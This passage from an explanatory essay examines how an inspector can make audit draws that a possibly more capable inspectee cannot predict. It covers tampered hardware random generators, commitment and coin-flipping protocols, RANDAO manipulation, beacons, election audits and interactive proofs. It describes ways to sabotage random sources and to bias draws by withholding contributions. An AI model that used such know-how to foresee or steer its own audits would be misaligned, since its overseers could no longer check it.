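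Processing can also hide a fault that the tests would otherwise catch. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Invisibility of a Physical Attack on QRNGs After Randomness Extraction*, attacked a quantum random number generator that gets its randomness from fluctuations in a diode's light. They added a 50-kilohertz square wave to the current driving the diode. The raw bits then had a correlation of 0.91 with the wave and failed every applicable test. They then put the same bits through a standard extractor, which condensed each 2,048 bits into 1,024, and the output passed all 15 tests.

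Chen and colleagues did not predict the final output, which would have been much harder. A correlation of 0.91 means the wave gave the wrong value for roughly 4% of raw bits, or about 90 in each block, and each output bit depends on about half the block. They also connected their signal generator directly to the drive current, which an outsider could not easily do. But they are right that a fully predictable input could pass in the same way.

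Looking at the raw bits is better, though an inspector should not expect them to pass these tests. The raw output in this experiment failed two of them even without the attack. Saarinen recommends modeling mathematically how the noise arises, then checking whether the raw noise matches the model. A Bell test can certify even devices that an adversary built, as long as no information leaks from the laboratory.

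### Tampering inside the chip

Many processors contain a hardware random number generator, and the inspector rarely knows everyone who helped make it. In 2013 Becker and colleagues worked out how to sabotage a design based on the generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The design collects physical noise and uses AES to turn it into 128-bit numbers. The AES step takes a 128-bit key and a 128-bit counter, both of which should be unpredictable.

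The sabotage fixes the whole key and 96 bits of the counter at values the attacker knows. Only 32 random bits remain, but AES scrambles them so well that the output passed NIST's tests. The chip also tests itself each time it starts by feeding in known data and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the output with a stored value. An attacker can get past this test by trying different values for the fixed bits until the checksum matches, which takes about two billion tries on average.

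For an inspectee that knows the fixed values, a 128-bit seed from this chip is no harder to find than a 32-bit one.

The change alters only the impurities that determine how the silicon conducts (the doping) in a few existing transistors, and adds no wires or transistors. Becker and colleagues thought this would be extremely hard to see. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal it, although an examiner may need up to 16 times as many images.

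Later work found changes that are harder to see. Chip designers build circuits from a library of small standard parts called cells. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) compared electron-microscope images of chips from four generations of manufacturing. Every generation had cells that looked identical or nearly identical but did different things, such as one that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. The researchers designed a hidden back door for a small processor by swapping such cells. Designers can avoid the confusable pairs with almost no overhead, but this helps only if the designer is honest.

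Microscopy also usually destroys the chip, so examiners can check only a sample. They then face the inspector's original problem, because a manufacturer that could predict the sample could keep those chips clean.

Tampering can also lie dormant, as Tipton's code did. *TroPUF* (2026) studied circuits that give each chip a kind of fingerprint. While the tampering was inactive, the fingerprints of different chips differed in about half their bits, as they should. After a trigger, they differed in only about 1% of their bits.

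An attacker can sometimes influence a random number generator without tampering with it. In October 2025 AMD disclosed a flaw in its Zen 5 processors that could let someone with access to the computer influence its hardware generator. Linux Journal's *AMD Confirms Zen 5 RNG Flaw* explains that the generator could return 0 far too often while reporting success. Tom's Hardware's *AMD confirms security vulnerability on Zen 5 based CPUs* reports that an engineer at Meta could reliably trigger this by requesting numbers constantly while another process kept about 90% of the memory busy. The extra zeros would cause too many audits if the inspector audits when the number falls below a cutoff, but would cancel audits if the rule is to audit above a cutoff.

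### Combining two sources

The main defence is to combine sources so that the inspectee has to control all of them. The exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕) of two bits is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Suppose X is a fair bit and Y is any bit that is independent of X. Then

P(X ⊕ Y = 0) = P(Y = 0)·P(X = 0) + P(Y = 1)·P(X = 1)
= ½·P(Y = 0) + ½·P(Y = 1) = ½.

Even if the inspectee knows or chose Y, the result is fair and the inspectee can't predict it, because X is equally likely to leave Y unchanged or flip it. The same holds for longer numbers combined bit by bit. The inspector should combine the numbers before applying the cutoff, because applying XOR to two separate yes-or-no draws, each with a 10% chance of yes, would produce audits 18% of the time.

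Combining sources helps even when neither is perfect. If the inspectee can guess each of two independent bits with 60% accuracy, it can guess their XOR correctly only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

The proof fails if whoever provides Y sees X first. The provider can then make the result 0 by setting Y equal to X, or 1 by setting Y to the opposite. X is still a fair bit, but Y is no longer independent of it. This can happen when a processor combines an outside number with one from its own generator, because the outside number may already be in its memory when it produces its own. The inspector can prevent this by writing down the processor's number before generating the outside one.

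A subtler problem arises if one company built both devices, because it may know both sequences and could then predict their XOR. Even honestly built devices may share a weakness. If the same ripple in the power supply drove two identical generators in step, X would equal Y and the XOR would always be 0, which is worse than using either device alone. The inspector could detect a simple copy by comparing the outputs, but not two sequences that the designer computed from secret keys. The inspector therefore has to judge independence by the devices' origins, and should prefer devices that come from different makers and use different physical principles.

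The two inputs also have to actually be combined. Juniper's second generator was supposed to protect against a flaw in the first, but it never ran, and nobody outside the company noticed for seven years. Audit draws are easier to check because, if the inspector records both inputs, a clerk can recompute the XOR by hand or on another computer.

### When the more capable party built the equipment

If the inspectee designed the inspector's chips, combining several of them may achieve little. Dorschel and colleagues limit their study to attackers who swap standard cells, because they see no practical defence against an attacker who can change anything.

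Engineers have suggested ways to reduce how much users must trust a chip's makers. Metzger (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, urged chip companies to give users access to the generator's raw output, so that users need not trust every person in a long supply chain. Kumari (2014), in *nasty attack vector to consider*, described the case for programmable chips, whose circuits users configure after buying them. The manufacturer should not know what each part of the chip will do, and so should not know which part to sabotage. This argument is weaker against a far more capable manufacturer, which might anticipate common designs or build in circuitry that recognises them.

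For a small number of audits, the inspector can roll an ordinary die instead of using chips. One hundred rolls give about 258 bits, enough for a 256-bit seed. Even if somebody had loaded the die so that one face came up a quarter of the time, the rolls would still have 200 bits of min-entropy. A plain die also has no clock, so nobody can program it to give biased rolls on a chosen date.

People can still rig simple devices, but the tampering can be easier to detect. In 1980, the announcer of a Pennsylvania lottery game arranged for someone to weight every ball except the 4s and 6s, and the draw came up 666. Unusual betting exposed the plot, but anyone with a sensitive scale could have detected the added weight before the draw. By contrast, finding the change in Juniper's software took a code review, and finding altered doping in a chip takes an electron microscope.

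The inspector can also combine a die with a machine it does not trust. The machine prints a digit from 0 to 9, and an official then rolls a ten-sided die. The inspector adds the two numbers and audits if the sum ends in 0, as it does when the machine prints 7 and the die shows 3. The machine's designer cannot change the 10% chance of an audit, because the machine prints its digit before the roll. The official should not see that digit until the die has landed, in case the official tries to cheat.

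Rolling dice for every random choice is too slow for an inspector that screens a million transactions a day. The inspector could roll dice only for the seed and let a computer generate the rest, but it would still have to trust that the computer used the seed and kept it secret. Running the same calculation on computers from unrelated makers would expose a computer that didn't use the seed, but it would not reveal a leak.

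A capable inspectee may be able to influence the source of randomness just by advising the inspector's staff, without access to the equipment. As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes, and an adviser could have recommended each of them for an innocent-sounding reason. Saarinen offers a rule that would have excluded Dual_EC_DRBG: mathematics that allows a secret key to match a generator's public constants is a warning sign, because a generator never needs it.

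Advice can also bias the outcome of a fair draw. Suppose an adviser persuades the inspector to draw again whenever the first result is an audit, perhaps because a car has broken down or the plant is short of staff. An audit then happens only if both draws result in one, so the rate falls from 10% to 1%. The inspector can prevent this with a written rule that the first draw always counts.

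## How can both sides trust a draw that neither controls?

An inspector that draws alone cannot prove to the inspectee that the draw was fair. A factory audited three times in one year may suspect that somebody is singling it out, and a state that has signed an arms-control treaty may suspect the other side of choosing sites it wants to spy on. The inspectee wants evidence that nobody picked the result, and the inspector needs the result to be unpredictable.

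Each side could name a digit, with an audit taking place when the sum ends in 0. The audit rate stays at 10% as long as at least one digit is random and independent of the other. But whoever names a digit second can choose it to force or prevent an audit. Two people in a room can avoid this by writing their digits on cards and turning them over together. If they are far apart, they need another way to fix both digits before either is revealed.

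### Flipping a coin by telephone

Blum (1981), in *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, imagined a divorced couple, Alice and Bob, who live in different cities and want to toss a coin for the car. The solution uses a commitment, a sealed value that its maker cannot change later (binding) and others cannot read before it is opened (hiding). For an audit, it works like this:

1. The inspector picks a random digit, seals it and sends the seal to the inspectee.
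2. The inspectee, who cannot read the sealed digit, announces a digit of its own.
3. The inspector opens the seal, and the inspectee checks that the digit fits it.
4. They add the two digits, and an audit follows if the sum ends in 0.

Blum built the seal from number theory. Bob multiplies two large primes, each of which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and tells Alice the product n but not the primes. Alice picks a number and sends Bob the remainder when its square is divided by n. Suppose n = 7 × 11 = 77 and Alice picks 10. She sends 23, because 100 = 77 + 23. The numbers below 77 whose squares leave 23 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. The Jacobi symbol, which is quick to calculate, is +1 for 10 and 67, and −1 for 32 and 45. Bob guesses whether the symbol for Alice's number is +1 or −1. She then reveals her number, and the coin is heads if he guessed right.

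Bob knows the primes, so he can list all four numbers, but two have each sign, so he can only guess the sign of Alice's. Unlimited computing power would not help him. Alice could cheat by revealing 32 instead of 10, but only if she can factor n. Anyone who knows both numbers can factor it, because their difference, 22, shares the factor 11 with 77. Blum thought a 160-digit n would be safe for five years. Mathematicians factored a number of that length in 2003, so Bob would now need a much longer one.

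Bob could also cheat by using primes of the wrong kind, for which all four roots of a square have the same sign. Alice can test for this by having Bob send 80 squares and asking for a root of each with a sign she picks at random. With a bad n, he can meet each request only half the time, so his chance of passing is 1 in 2^80.

Blum meant the method for someone who must choose at random, would prefer not to, and has to hide the choice from an opponent. An inspector with a secret schedule is in this position. If the inspector takes Alice's role, it gets random bits that the inspectee helped to choose but does not know, and it can prove at the end of the year that it followed them.

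### Whose computing power each seal has to withstand

Blum's seal hides the value perfectly, but it binds Alice only if she cannot factor n. No classical seal between two parties can both hide and bind perfectly. If a seal can be validly opened to two different values, Alice could use unlimited computing power to find both openings and decide later which to use. If it can be validly opened to only one value, Bob could use the same power to find that value by trying every possible opening.

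Quantum messages do not remove this limit. Mayers, Lo and Chau proved this in the 1990s, as Dunnill and Doosti (2026) explain in *Statistically-Secure Bit Commitment and Coin Flipping Protocols Based on Quantum Hardware Assumptions*. If the seal hides the value well enough, Alice can keep particles entangled with those she sends and measure them only after deciding what to reveal. Dunnill and Doosti get around the theorem by adding a hardware device that they assume nobody can open or tamper with, but a far more capable inspectee might well do both.

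The inspector and inspectee can instead choose the seal according to who would want to break it. When the inspector seals a schedule in advance, the inspectee wants to read it, so hiding has to be unconditional, while binding only has to withstand the inspector's computing power. When the inspectee seals its records so that it cannot alter them after learning which ones the inspector will check, binding has to be unconditional, and hiding only has to withstand the inspector's computing power.

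Neither kind needs factoring or elliptic curves. An inspector can seal a digit by hashing it together with a random 1,024-bit number. Without that number, the inspectee could hash all ten digits and see which one matches. If the hash is 256 bits long and behaves like a random function, about 2^768 random numbers would produce the same hash for each digit, so even an inspectee that could list them all would learn almost nothing about the digit.

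The inspectee can seal its records, one bit at a time, with a method Moni Naor published in 1991. The inspector first sends a random 768-bit string, R. The inspectee then uses a pseudo-random generator to stretch a secret 256-bit seed into 768 bits. To seal a 0, it sends the stretched seed. To seal a 1, it sends the stretched seed combined with R by XOR. To be able to open the same seal as either a 0 or a 1, the inspectee would need two seeds whose outputs give R when combined by XOR. There are at most 2^512 pairs of seeds and 2^768 possible values of R, so the chance that such a pair exists is at most 1 in 2^256, however much computing power the inspectee has.

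An inspectee with unlimited computing power could still work out a generator's seed from past audits, so the inspector should seal a separate random draw for each period and open it when that period ends.

### The party that opens last

In Blum's protocol, the inspector knows the result as soon as the inspectee announces its digit, while the inspectee has to wait for the inspector to open the seal. An inspector that dislikes the result could claim that the line went dead. Blum's remedy was to have both parties sign their messages, so that a court could force either of them to finish.

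Without such a remedy, the last party to open can influence the draw by staying silent. The best-studied case is Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. It divides time into epochs of 32 slots, each 12 seconds long, and draws a participant to add a block of transactions in each slot. A participant's chance of being drawn is proportional to its stake, the money it has deposited. The draws use a running random value called RANDAO. Whoever adds a block signs the epoch number with a private key, and the network hashes the signature and XORs the hash into RANDAO.

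Participants cannot choose their contributions, because each key gives only one valid signature, but they can skip their turn. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) describes a participant that holds the last two slots of an epoch. It can add both blocks, only the first, only the second or neither, and can calculate in advance which participants each choice would select for a later epoch. With the last k slots, it can choose among 2^k results.

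The table applies this to a draw with a 10% audit rate. The inspectee controls the last few contributions and can withhold any of them, so it faces an audit only if every result it can produce would trigger one.

| Final contributions the inspectee controls | Results it can choose from | Chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 1% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.000001% |

Manipulating Ethereum's randomness yields much less. Alpturer and Weinberg calculated that a participant with 10% of the stake can propose at most 10.19% of the blocks, and one with 20% at most 20.68%. The participant with 10% holds the last slot in only one epoch in ten, and it loses a reward whenever it skips a turn. In an audit, an inspected party that withholds its contribution loses nothing unless the rules penalise it.

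The gain from manipulating a draw also depends on what the draw is worth. In *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026) added a large bonus for getting five or more blocks in a row, since such a run could let someone manipulate a price feed. For a participant with a quarter of the stake, the bonus raised the gain from about 4% to about 7%. The bonus is illustrative, and price-feed attacks of this kind are rare on Ethereum today.

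Alpturer and colleagues also found that a large enough penalty for skipping slots near the end of an epoch makes honest behaviour close to the best policy. Do, Tran and Le (2024), in *RANDAO-based RNG*, instead propose splitting secrets among the participants, so that the others can reconstruct a contribution that someone withholds. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) randomizes the order in which participants open their values, which makes it harder to plan on being last.

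### How much a quitter can gain

More rounds of messages can shrink the advantage of quitting but never remove it. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered two parties who exchange messages for r rounds and then each announce a bit. If their bits always agree when both are honest, one of them can shift the other's bit away from 50% by at least

1 / (8r + 2).

This bound is 10 percentage points for one round and about 1 point for twelve. At every stage, each party has a fallback, the bit it would announce if the other quit. The two fallbacks are independent before the first message and identical after the last. At some point in between, one party learns something about the result before the other's fallback reflects it, and it can quit if what it learns is unfavorable. Cleve defined 4r + 1 simple strategies of this kind and proved that their average effect is at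 least as large as the bound. A quitter needs no more computing power than an honest party, so the bound holds even if every seal is unbreakable.

Cleve also described a protocol in which the parties flip r coins one after another and take the majority. A party that quits can change the balance by at most one coin, so the bias shrinks as 1/√r. Cryptographers have since found protocols whose bias shrinks as 1/r, which matches the rate of the bound.

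The bound assumes that an honest party still has to announce a nearly fair bit after the other quits. An inspection agreement can drop this requirement by mandating an audit of any inspectee that quits. An inspectee that always prefers "no audit" then gains nothing by quitting. A forfeit for the inspector is harder to choose, because a vindictive inspector wants more audits and a lazy one wants fewer. Publishing every refusal to open a seal would at least expose both kinds of inspector.

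Adding neutral participants also helps. Under the usual cryptographic assumptions, some protocols keep the bias negligible as long as fewer than half of the participants cheat. Cleve proved that this guarantee fails once half of them cheat. An inspector and an inspectee who do not trust each other could therefore add a third participant, provided it colludes with neither.

### When either party may have unlimited computing power

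No coin flip over an ordinary telephone line is safe if both sides have unlimited computing power. *Cheat-Penalised Quantum Weak Coin-Flipping* (Arora, Miller and colleagues, 2025) traces this to a theorem of von Neumann about two-player games. The conversation is like a finite game of chess without draws, in which Alice wins on heads and Bob wins on tails. One of them must have a strategy that always wins, and could find it with unlimited computing power. Even modest protection depends on computationally hard problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Coin Flipping* shows that if a protocol keeps a cheater's bias below 25 percentage points, P cannot equal NP.

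Under the theorem, either party could have the winning strategy. In Blum's protocol it is Alice, who could win by factoring n. If the inspector plays Alice, the inspectee playing Bob cannot do better than guess, even if it is far more capable. The theorem therefore matters mainly when the inspector might also have enough computing power to break the seal, for example when two states with equally advanced AI systems inspect each other.

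Quantum messages offer some protection against a party that tries to bias a shared coin flip. Strong coin flipping must stop a cheater from favouring either result, while in weak coin flipping each party is known to want a different result. Alexei Kitaev found the limit for the strong kind. The highest probability with which a cheating Alice can force heads on an honest Bob, multiplied by the highest probability with which a cheating Bob can force heads on an honest Alice, is at least 1/2, the probability of heads in an honest flip. One of the two probabilities must therefore be at least 1/√2, or about 0.707. *Toward a general theory of quantum games* gives a short proof of the limit, and Chailloux and Kerenidis (2009), in *Optimal quantum strong coin flipping*, found a protocol that can get arbitrarily close to it.

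A cheater can raise a result's probability by a larger factor when a draw has more than two possible results. If two parties use quantum messages to draw one of ten sites, a cheater can raise the probability of some site from 10% to at least 31.6%, according to a formula in *Unconditionally secure relativistic multi-party biased coin flipping and die rolling* (Pitalúa-García, 2021).

Weak coin flipping is enough for a yes-or-no audit draw if the inspectee wants no audit and the inspector wants one. The protocol doesn't have to stop the inspectee from forcing an audit on itself, because the inspector wants that outcome anyway. Mochon's *Quantum weak coin flipping with arbitrarily small bias* (2007) constructs a series of protocols in which a cheater wins with probability close to (k + 1)/(2k + 1). This probability is 2/3 for k = 1 and 3/5 for k = 2, and it approaches 1/2 as k grows.

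The difficulty is the number of messages. Miller (2019), in *The Impossibility of Efficient Quantum Weak Coin-Flipping*, proved that it must grow exponentially with 1/√ε, where ε is the bias. Arora and colleagues showed that penalizing cheaters who get caught helps. If the penalty is just 1% of the value of winning, a protocol with 24 qubits can bring the bias down to 10^−8, but it still needs 10^16 messages, which would take nearly four months at a billion a second. If the penalty equals the value of winning, 25,180 messages bring the bias down to 0.09.

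Experiments are still far from these limits. *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (Bozzio, Crépeau and colleagues, 2024) reviews strong coin flips over a few tens of kilometres of optical fibre, in which a cheater could get the result it wanted 80% to 90% of the time. That is still better than comparable classical protocols that don't rely on any problem being hard to compute. *Single-Photon Advantage in Quantum Cryptography Beyond QKD* (Vajner, Kaymazlar and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment that used single photons to produce about a thousand flips a second, and improved on earlier versions that used faint laser pulses. *Experimental cheat-sensitive quantum weak coin flipping* (2022) reports the first weak flip, over a few kilometres of fibre.

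### Using the speed of light

Kent's *Coin Tossing is Strictly Weaker than Bit Commitment* describes a simpler method that needs neither quantum equipment nor computationally hard problems. The two parties, Alice and Bob, each have laboratories at the same two distant sites. At an agreed moment, Alice's staff at the first site give Bob's staff a random bit, while Bob's staff at the second site give Alice's staff one. The result is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

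If the sites are 3,000 kilometres apart, light takes 10 milliseconds to travel between them. A party that receives the other's bit within 5 milliseconds of the agreed moment knows that the sender, however intelligent or however much computing power it has, could not yet have heard about the bit at the other site. Pitalúa-García extended the method to any number of parties and results, with any probabilities they agree on, so it could run a 10% audit draw.

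Each party has to control its own laboratories and know its own position and the time. Bozzio and colleagues warn that an attacker might fake the satellite signals often used for this timing, so an inspector facing a capable inspectee should bring its own atomic clocks. *Security in Quantum Cryptography* (2021) discusses a subtler risk. Someone flipping coins with two parties at once can relay their messages so that both flips come out the same. Each flip is still fair, but they are no longer independent. An inspectee facing two inspectors, each with a 10% audit rate, might use this to make their audits coincide, so together they cover 10% of days instead of 19%.

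Both parties learn the result within moments, so the method suits audits that begin at once but cannot keep a schedule secret for a year. Kent proved that no finite series of fair coin tosses, even with quantum messages added, can produce a permanent commitment. Experimenters have demonstrated temporary commitments that rely on the speed of light. Bozzio and colleagues describe one between Geneva and Singapore that lasted 15 milliseconds, and a later design that kept a bit sealed for 24 hours through a continual exchange of messages.

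### Dice, beacons and delay functions

When hundreds of inspectees or a whole electorate must trust the same draw, they need a public procedure because they cannot all exchange seals with the inspector.

Colorado uses dice to choose which ballots to check in its election audits. Each county first submits a file showing how its machines read every ballot, along with a hash of the file. At a public meeting, people then take turns rolling ten-sided dice until they have 20 digits. A generator based on the hash function SHA-256 turns those digits into a list of paper ballots for officials to compare with the machine records, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

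The last roll matters most. Suppose the sample would normally expose a fraud 90% of the time, but an accomplice can choose the final digit after seeing the other 19. The audit then catches the fraud only if all ten possible samples would expose it, which happens about 35% of the time (0.9^10). The organisers can prevent this by letting observers supply the dice and never repeating a roll.

A randomness beacon lets the two sides make a draw without meeting. NIST's beacon, which is separate from the Bell-test beacon CURBy, has run since 2013 and publishes a pulse containing 512 random bits every minute. Each pulse includes a hash of the random value that will go into the next one, so NIST cannot change that value at the last moment. Users still have to trust NIST not to hand-pick the values before it publishes their hashes, and not to reveal them early. NIST signs the pulses with RSA. Someone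 who broke RSA could forge a pulse but could not predict a real one.

The drand beacon divides trust among several organisations. Cloudflare, the Swiss university EPFL, the University of Chile and others launched it in 2019. Each operator holds a share of a secret key, and any majority of them can sign the number of the current round. The hash of that signature is the random output. Every majority produces the same signature, so an operator cannot change the result by staying silent, which is possible in RANDAO. However, a majority that colluded could compute all future outputs.

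The drand signatures use an elliptic curve, and anyone who could compute the secret key from the public key could predict every future output. If the suspected attack on 256-bit curves also works on drand's curve, whose group is about as large, an inspectee with that attack could predict any audit draw based on drand.

Delay functions are another way to keep the last contributor from steering the draw. Everyone submits a number within, say, ten minutes, and a computer then runs the combined numbers through a calculation that takes a day. The last contributor cannot finish the calculation before the deadline, so it cannot tell whether withholding its number would help. Dan Boneh and colleagues set out the requirements for these functions in 2018, including a short proof that lets others check the answer quickly.

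The usual calculation repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after division by a large N. Nobody knows how to skip steps without the factors of N. With N = 77, for example, the factors 7 and 11 are enough to work out that 100 squarings normally give the same result as four. Users therefore have to trust that whoever generated N destroyed the factors, and assume that nobody can do the squaring much faster than they can. An inspectee that was 144 times faster would finish a day-long calculation in ten minutes. In 2024 Alex Biryukov and colleagues showed that massive parallel computing can speed up several other proposed delay functions that designers had thought strictly sequential. A method that relies on limits to the inspectee's speed is a poor choice when the inspectee is far more capable than the inspector.

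| Arrangement | Whom users have to trust | Mathematics | Effect of a break in RSA or elliptic curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public dice | The people who supply and roll the dice | SHA-256 | None |
| NIST beacon | NIST | Hash functions and RSA signatures | An attacker could forge pulses but not predict them |
| drand | A majority of the operators | Elliptic-curve signatures | An attacker could predict every pulse |
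| RANDAO | Whoever holds the last slots | Elliptic-curve signatures and a hash function | An attacker could predict other participants' contributions |
| Delay function based on squaring | Whoever generated N | Factoring, and a limit on computing speed | An attacker who can factor N could get the result before the deadline |

All five make the result public, so none can keep an inspection secret by itself, but an inspector can combine any of them with a seal. With a beacon, for example, the inspector seals a random number, names a future pulse, and uses both to draw the schedule. At the end of the year it opens the seal so that every inspectee can check the draws. An inspectee that could predict the beacon still could not predict the schedule, because it would not know the sealed number. But an inspector that could predict the beacon could choose its number to get the schedule it wanted.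 The inspectees could prevent this by rolling dice after the inspector seals its number.

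## Does drawing the audit after the act remove the problem?

An inspector can let the inspectee act first and hand over a record that it can no longer change. The inspector then generates the random number that decides which acts to check. For example, a tax office might collect every return by 30 April and draw the ones to audit on 1 May.

When the inspectee decides whether to cheat, there is no seed to compute, no device to measure, and no hotel booking to reveal whom the inspector will audit. To predict the draw, the inspectee would have to know the result of a physical event that has not happened yet. If that event is a quantum measurement, nothing anyone could learn at the time of the act reveals the result, and a Bell test can certify this without assuming any limit on the predictor's intelligence. The inspectee also could not receive the result before the measurement, because known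 physics allows no signals into the past.

Ordinary dice rolled the next morning are nearly as safe, since the inspectee would have to predict many hours ahead how people will throw them. But an inspectee that rigged the source in advance, as Eddie Tipton did with the lottery generator, knows the result before it acts. A late draw therefore needs a source that the inspectee did not build, or several sources combined.

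### What a 5% audit catches

Suppose the inspector checks each act independently with probability 5% and detects every violation it checks. If there are n violations, they all escape with probability 0.95^n, so the inspector catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.95^n.

| Violations | Chance that the inspector catches at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 90 | 99% |

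As a rule of thumb, an inspector with audit rate p has a 95% chance of catching someone who commits 3/p violations, which is 60 violations at a rate of 5% or 300 at 1%. These figures apply to any inspectee who has to act before the draw. If the inspector drew the schedule first and the inspectee could predict it, every percentage in the table would be zero.

A late draw does not raise the audit rate, though, so a single violation still escapes detection 95% of the time. Suppose the inspector reviews a whole year at once, and an inspectee caught even once loses all its gains and pays a penalty of 90. If each violation gains 10, the inspectee does best by committing about ten, for an average profit of about 24. It expects a loss only if it commits more than 27. To make even a single violation unprofitable, the inspector would have to raise the penalty to 190 or double the audit rate.

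### Elections: results first, dice second

Election officials already draw the audit after the act. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result, and keep sampling until the evidence for the result is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance they accept of letting a wrong outcome stand.

Colorado rolls the dice for its audit only after the vote, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). Orange County, California, combines its dice rolls with a ballot manifest, which lists where all the ballots are stored. Observers can then reproduce the sample themselves, according to the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*. Their ability to do so does no harm, because nobody had the seed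 while there was still time to change the results.

The samples can be small. *Risk-limiting audit* gives the example of 64,000 ballots, a winning margin of 8% and a risk limit of 10%. Officials need to check about 80 ballots on average if they can compare each one with the machine's record of it. If they can only read the votes on the paper, they need about 700. If the machines report only totals for batches of 500, officials need to check 26 batches, or 13,000 ballots.

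A margin of 8% is 5,120 votes. Switching a ballot from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so a wrong outcome requires at least 2,560 wrongly recorded ballots, or 4% of the total. A sample of 57 ballots has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. Real audits need somewhat larger samples because they have to allow for harmless scanning errors. But someone who knew the 80 ballots in advance could leave those alone and switch 2,560 of the other 63,920. The same fraud would be possible if officials rolled the dice while a county could still edit its results.

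These audits work even against someone who does not fear punishment, because if the sample contains too many errors, officials count all the paper ballots and correct the result.

### Testing a voting machine after it commits

Some electronic systems encrypt each vote, which leaves voters unable to see whether the machine encrypted the vote they chose. The Benaloh challenge, named after the cryptographer Josh Benaloh, lets them test it. Jamroga, in *Pretty Good Strategies for Benaloh Challenge*, describes the procedure:

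1. The voter fills in a ballot and sends it to the machine.
2. The machine encrypts the ballot and shows the voter the encrypted version, which commits the machine to it.
3. The voter either casts the encrypted ballot or has the encryption opened to check it.
4. A ballot that the voter opens no longer counts, and the voter starts again.

The voting machine has to alter a vote before the voter reveals whether they will check it. If each voter has a 5% chance of testing the machine, a machine that tries to alter 60 votes has a 95% chance of getting caught.

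Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague modelled this as an inspection game and concluded that election authorities could not give voters a sensible strategy. Voters have to randomize, because a machine that knows which round a voter will cast in can cheat in that round. Suppose the rules allow five rounds. The voter has to cast in the fifth, so the machine can cheat safely then. Culnane and Teague reasoned that the voter should therefore cast in the fourth, but the machine could then cheat in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the first.

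Jamroga found a mistake in this argument. A voter who is certain to cast in the fourth round is also certain to be cheated there, so testing the machine sometimes still makes sense. If the machine's owner gains 1 from altering a vote and loses 4 if caught, the voter's equilibrium strategy is to cast immediately with probability 80%, after one test with probability 16%, and after two with probability 3.2%, with each later probability a fifth of the one before. One fifth is also the deterrence threshold for these payoffs, 1/(1 + 4).

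A simpler plan protects the voter better if the number of rounds is unlimited. The voter tests with a probability slightly above 20% in every round, regardless of what happened before. At 21%, the machine's owner gains 0.79 and loses 0.84 on average from an attempt to cheat, so cheating always has a negative expected payoff. Culnane and Teague were right that this is not a Nash equilibrium, because a voter facing an honest machine would prefer not to test. Jamroga replies that voters can commit to a strategy in advance, as an inspector does by announcing its audit rate, and proves that some plan of this kind always leaves them better off than the equilibrium. Since people are poor at choosing randomly, the voter should roll a die once the encrypted ballot appears.

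### A weak checker and an all-powerful prover

In these examples, the checker can recognise a violation. A far more capable inspectee might make claims that the inspector could never work out for itself. Interactive proofs model this situation with a prover that has unlimited computing power and a verifier that can carry out only feasible computations. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover may get a false claim accepted with probability above 1/3. Repeating the test can make both kinds of error arbitrarily rare.

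Arora and Barak give an example in *Computational Complexity* (2007). Marla says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. To test her, Arthur pours one into each of two unmarked cups while her back is turned, choosing at random which goes on the left. If she cannot tell them apart, her chance of identifying the cups correctly 50 times in a row is about one in a quadrillion. If she knew his choices beforehand, she could pass without tasting either drink.

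The same trick works for a harder question. Suppose a prover claims that two large networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, an all-powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same network with different labels, the shuffled copy doesn't show which one was picked, so the prover is right only half the time. The verifier can therefore check the claim without being able to compare the networks itself.

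The National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) calls both interaction and randomness "absolutely vital" to the theory of interactive proofs. If the verifier's questions follow a fixed rule, the prover can work them out in advance and write down its answers as a single document. The conversation is then equivalent to a written proof, so the verifier can check only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are easy to check. If the verifier uses unpredictable coin flips to choose its questions, it can check everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory but any amount of time. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

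The verifier had to hide its coins in the network test, but Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that any interactive proof can be converted into one with at most two more rounds in which the verifier tosses its coins openly and shows the results to the prover. Arora and Barak explain this with Merlin, the all-powerful prover, and Arthur, the verifier. Merlin can see Arthur's past tosses by magic, but he "cannot predict the coins that Arthur will toss in the future". An inspector that draws the audit after the act is in Arthur's position, so it can publish the result at once.

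### One random point

Many of these proofs turn a claim about a long calculation into a claim that two polynomials are equal. A polynomial of degree d is a sum of multiples of powers of x, up to x^d. Verifiers usually work in a finite field, a number system with only q elements, such as the remainders after division by a prime number.

Two different polynomials of degree at most d can agree at no more than d points. If a prover falsely claims that two such polynomials are equal, and the verifier compares them at one random point from a field of q elements, the claim passes with probability at most d/q. Verified zkEVM's *Formally Verified Arguments of Knowledge in Lean* includes this bound among the building blocks of modern proof systems.

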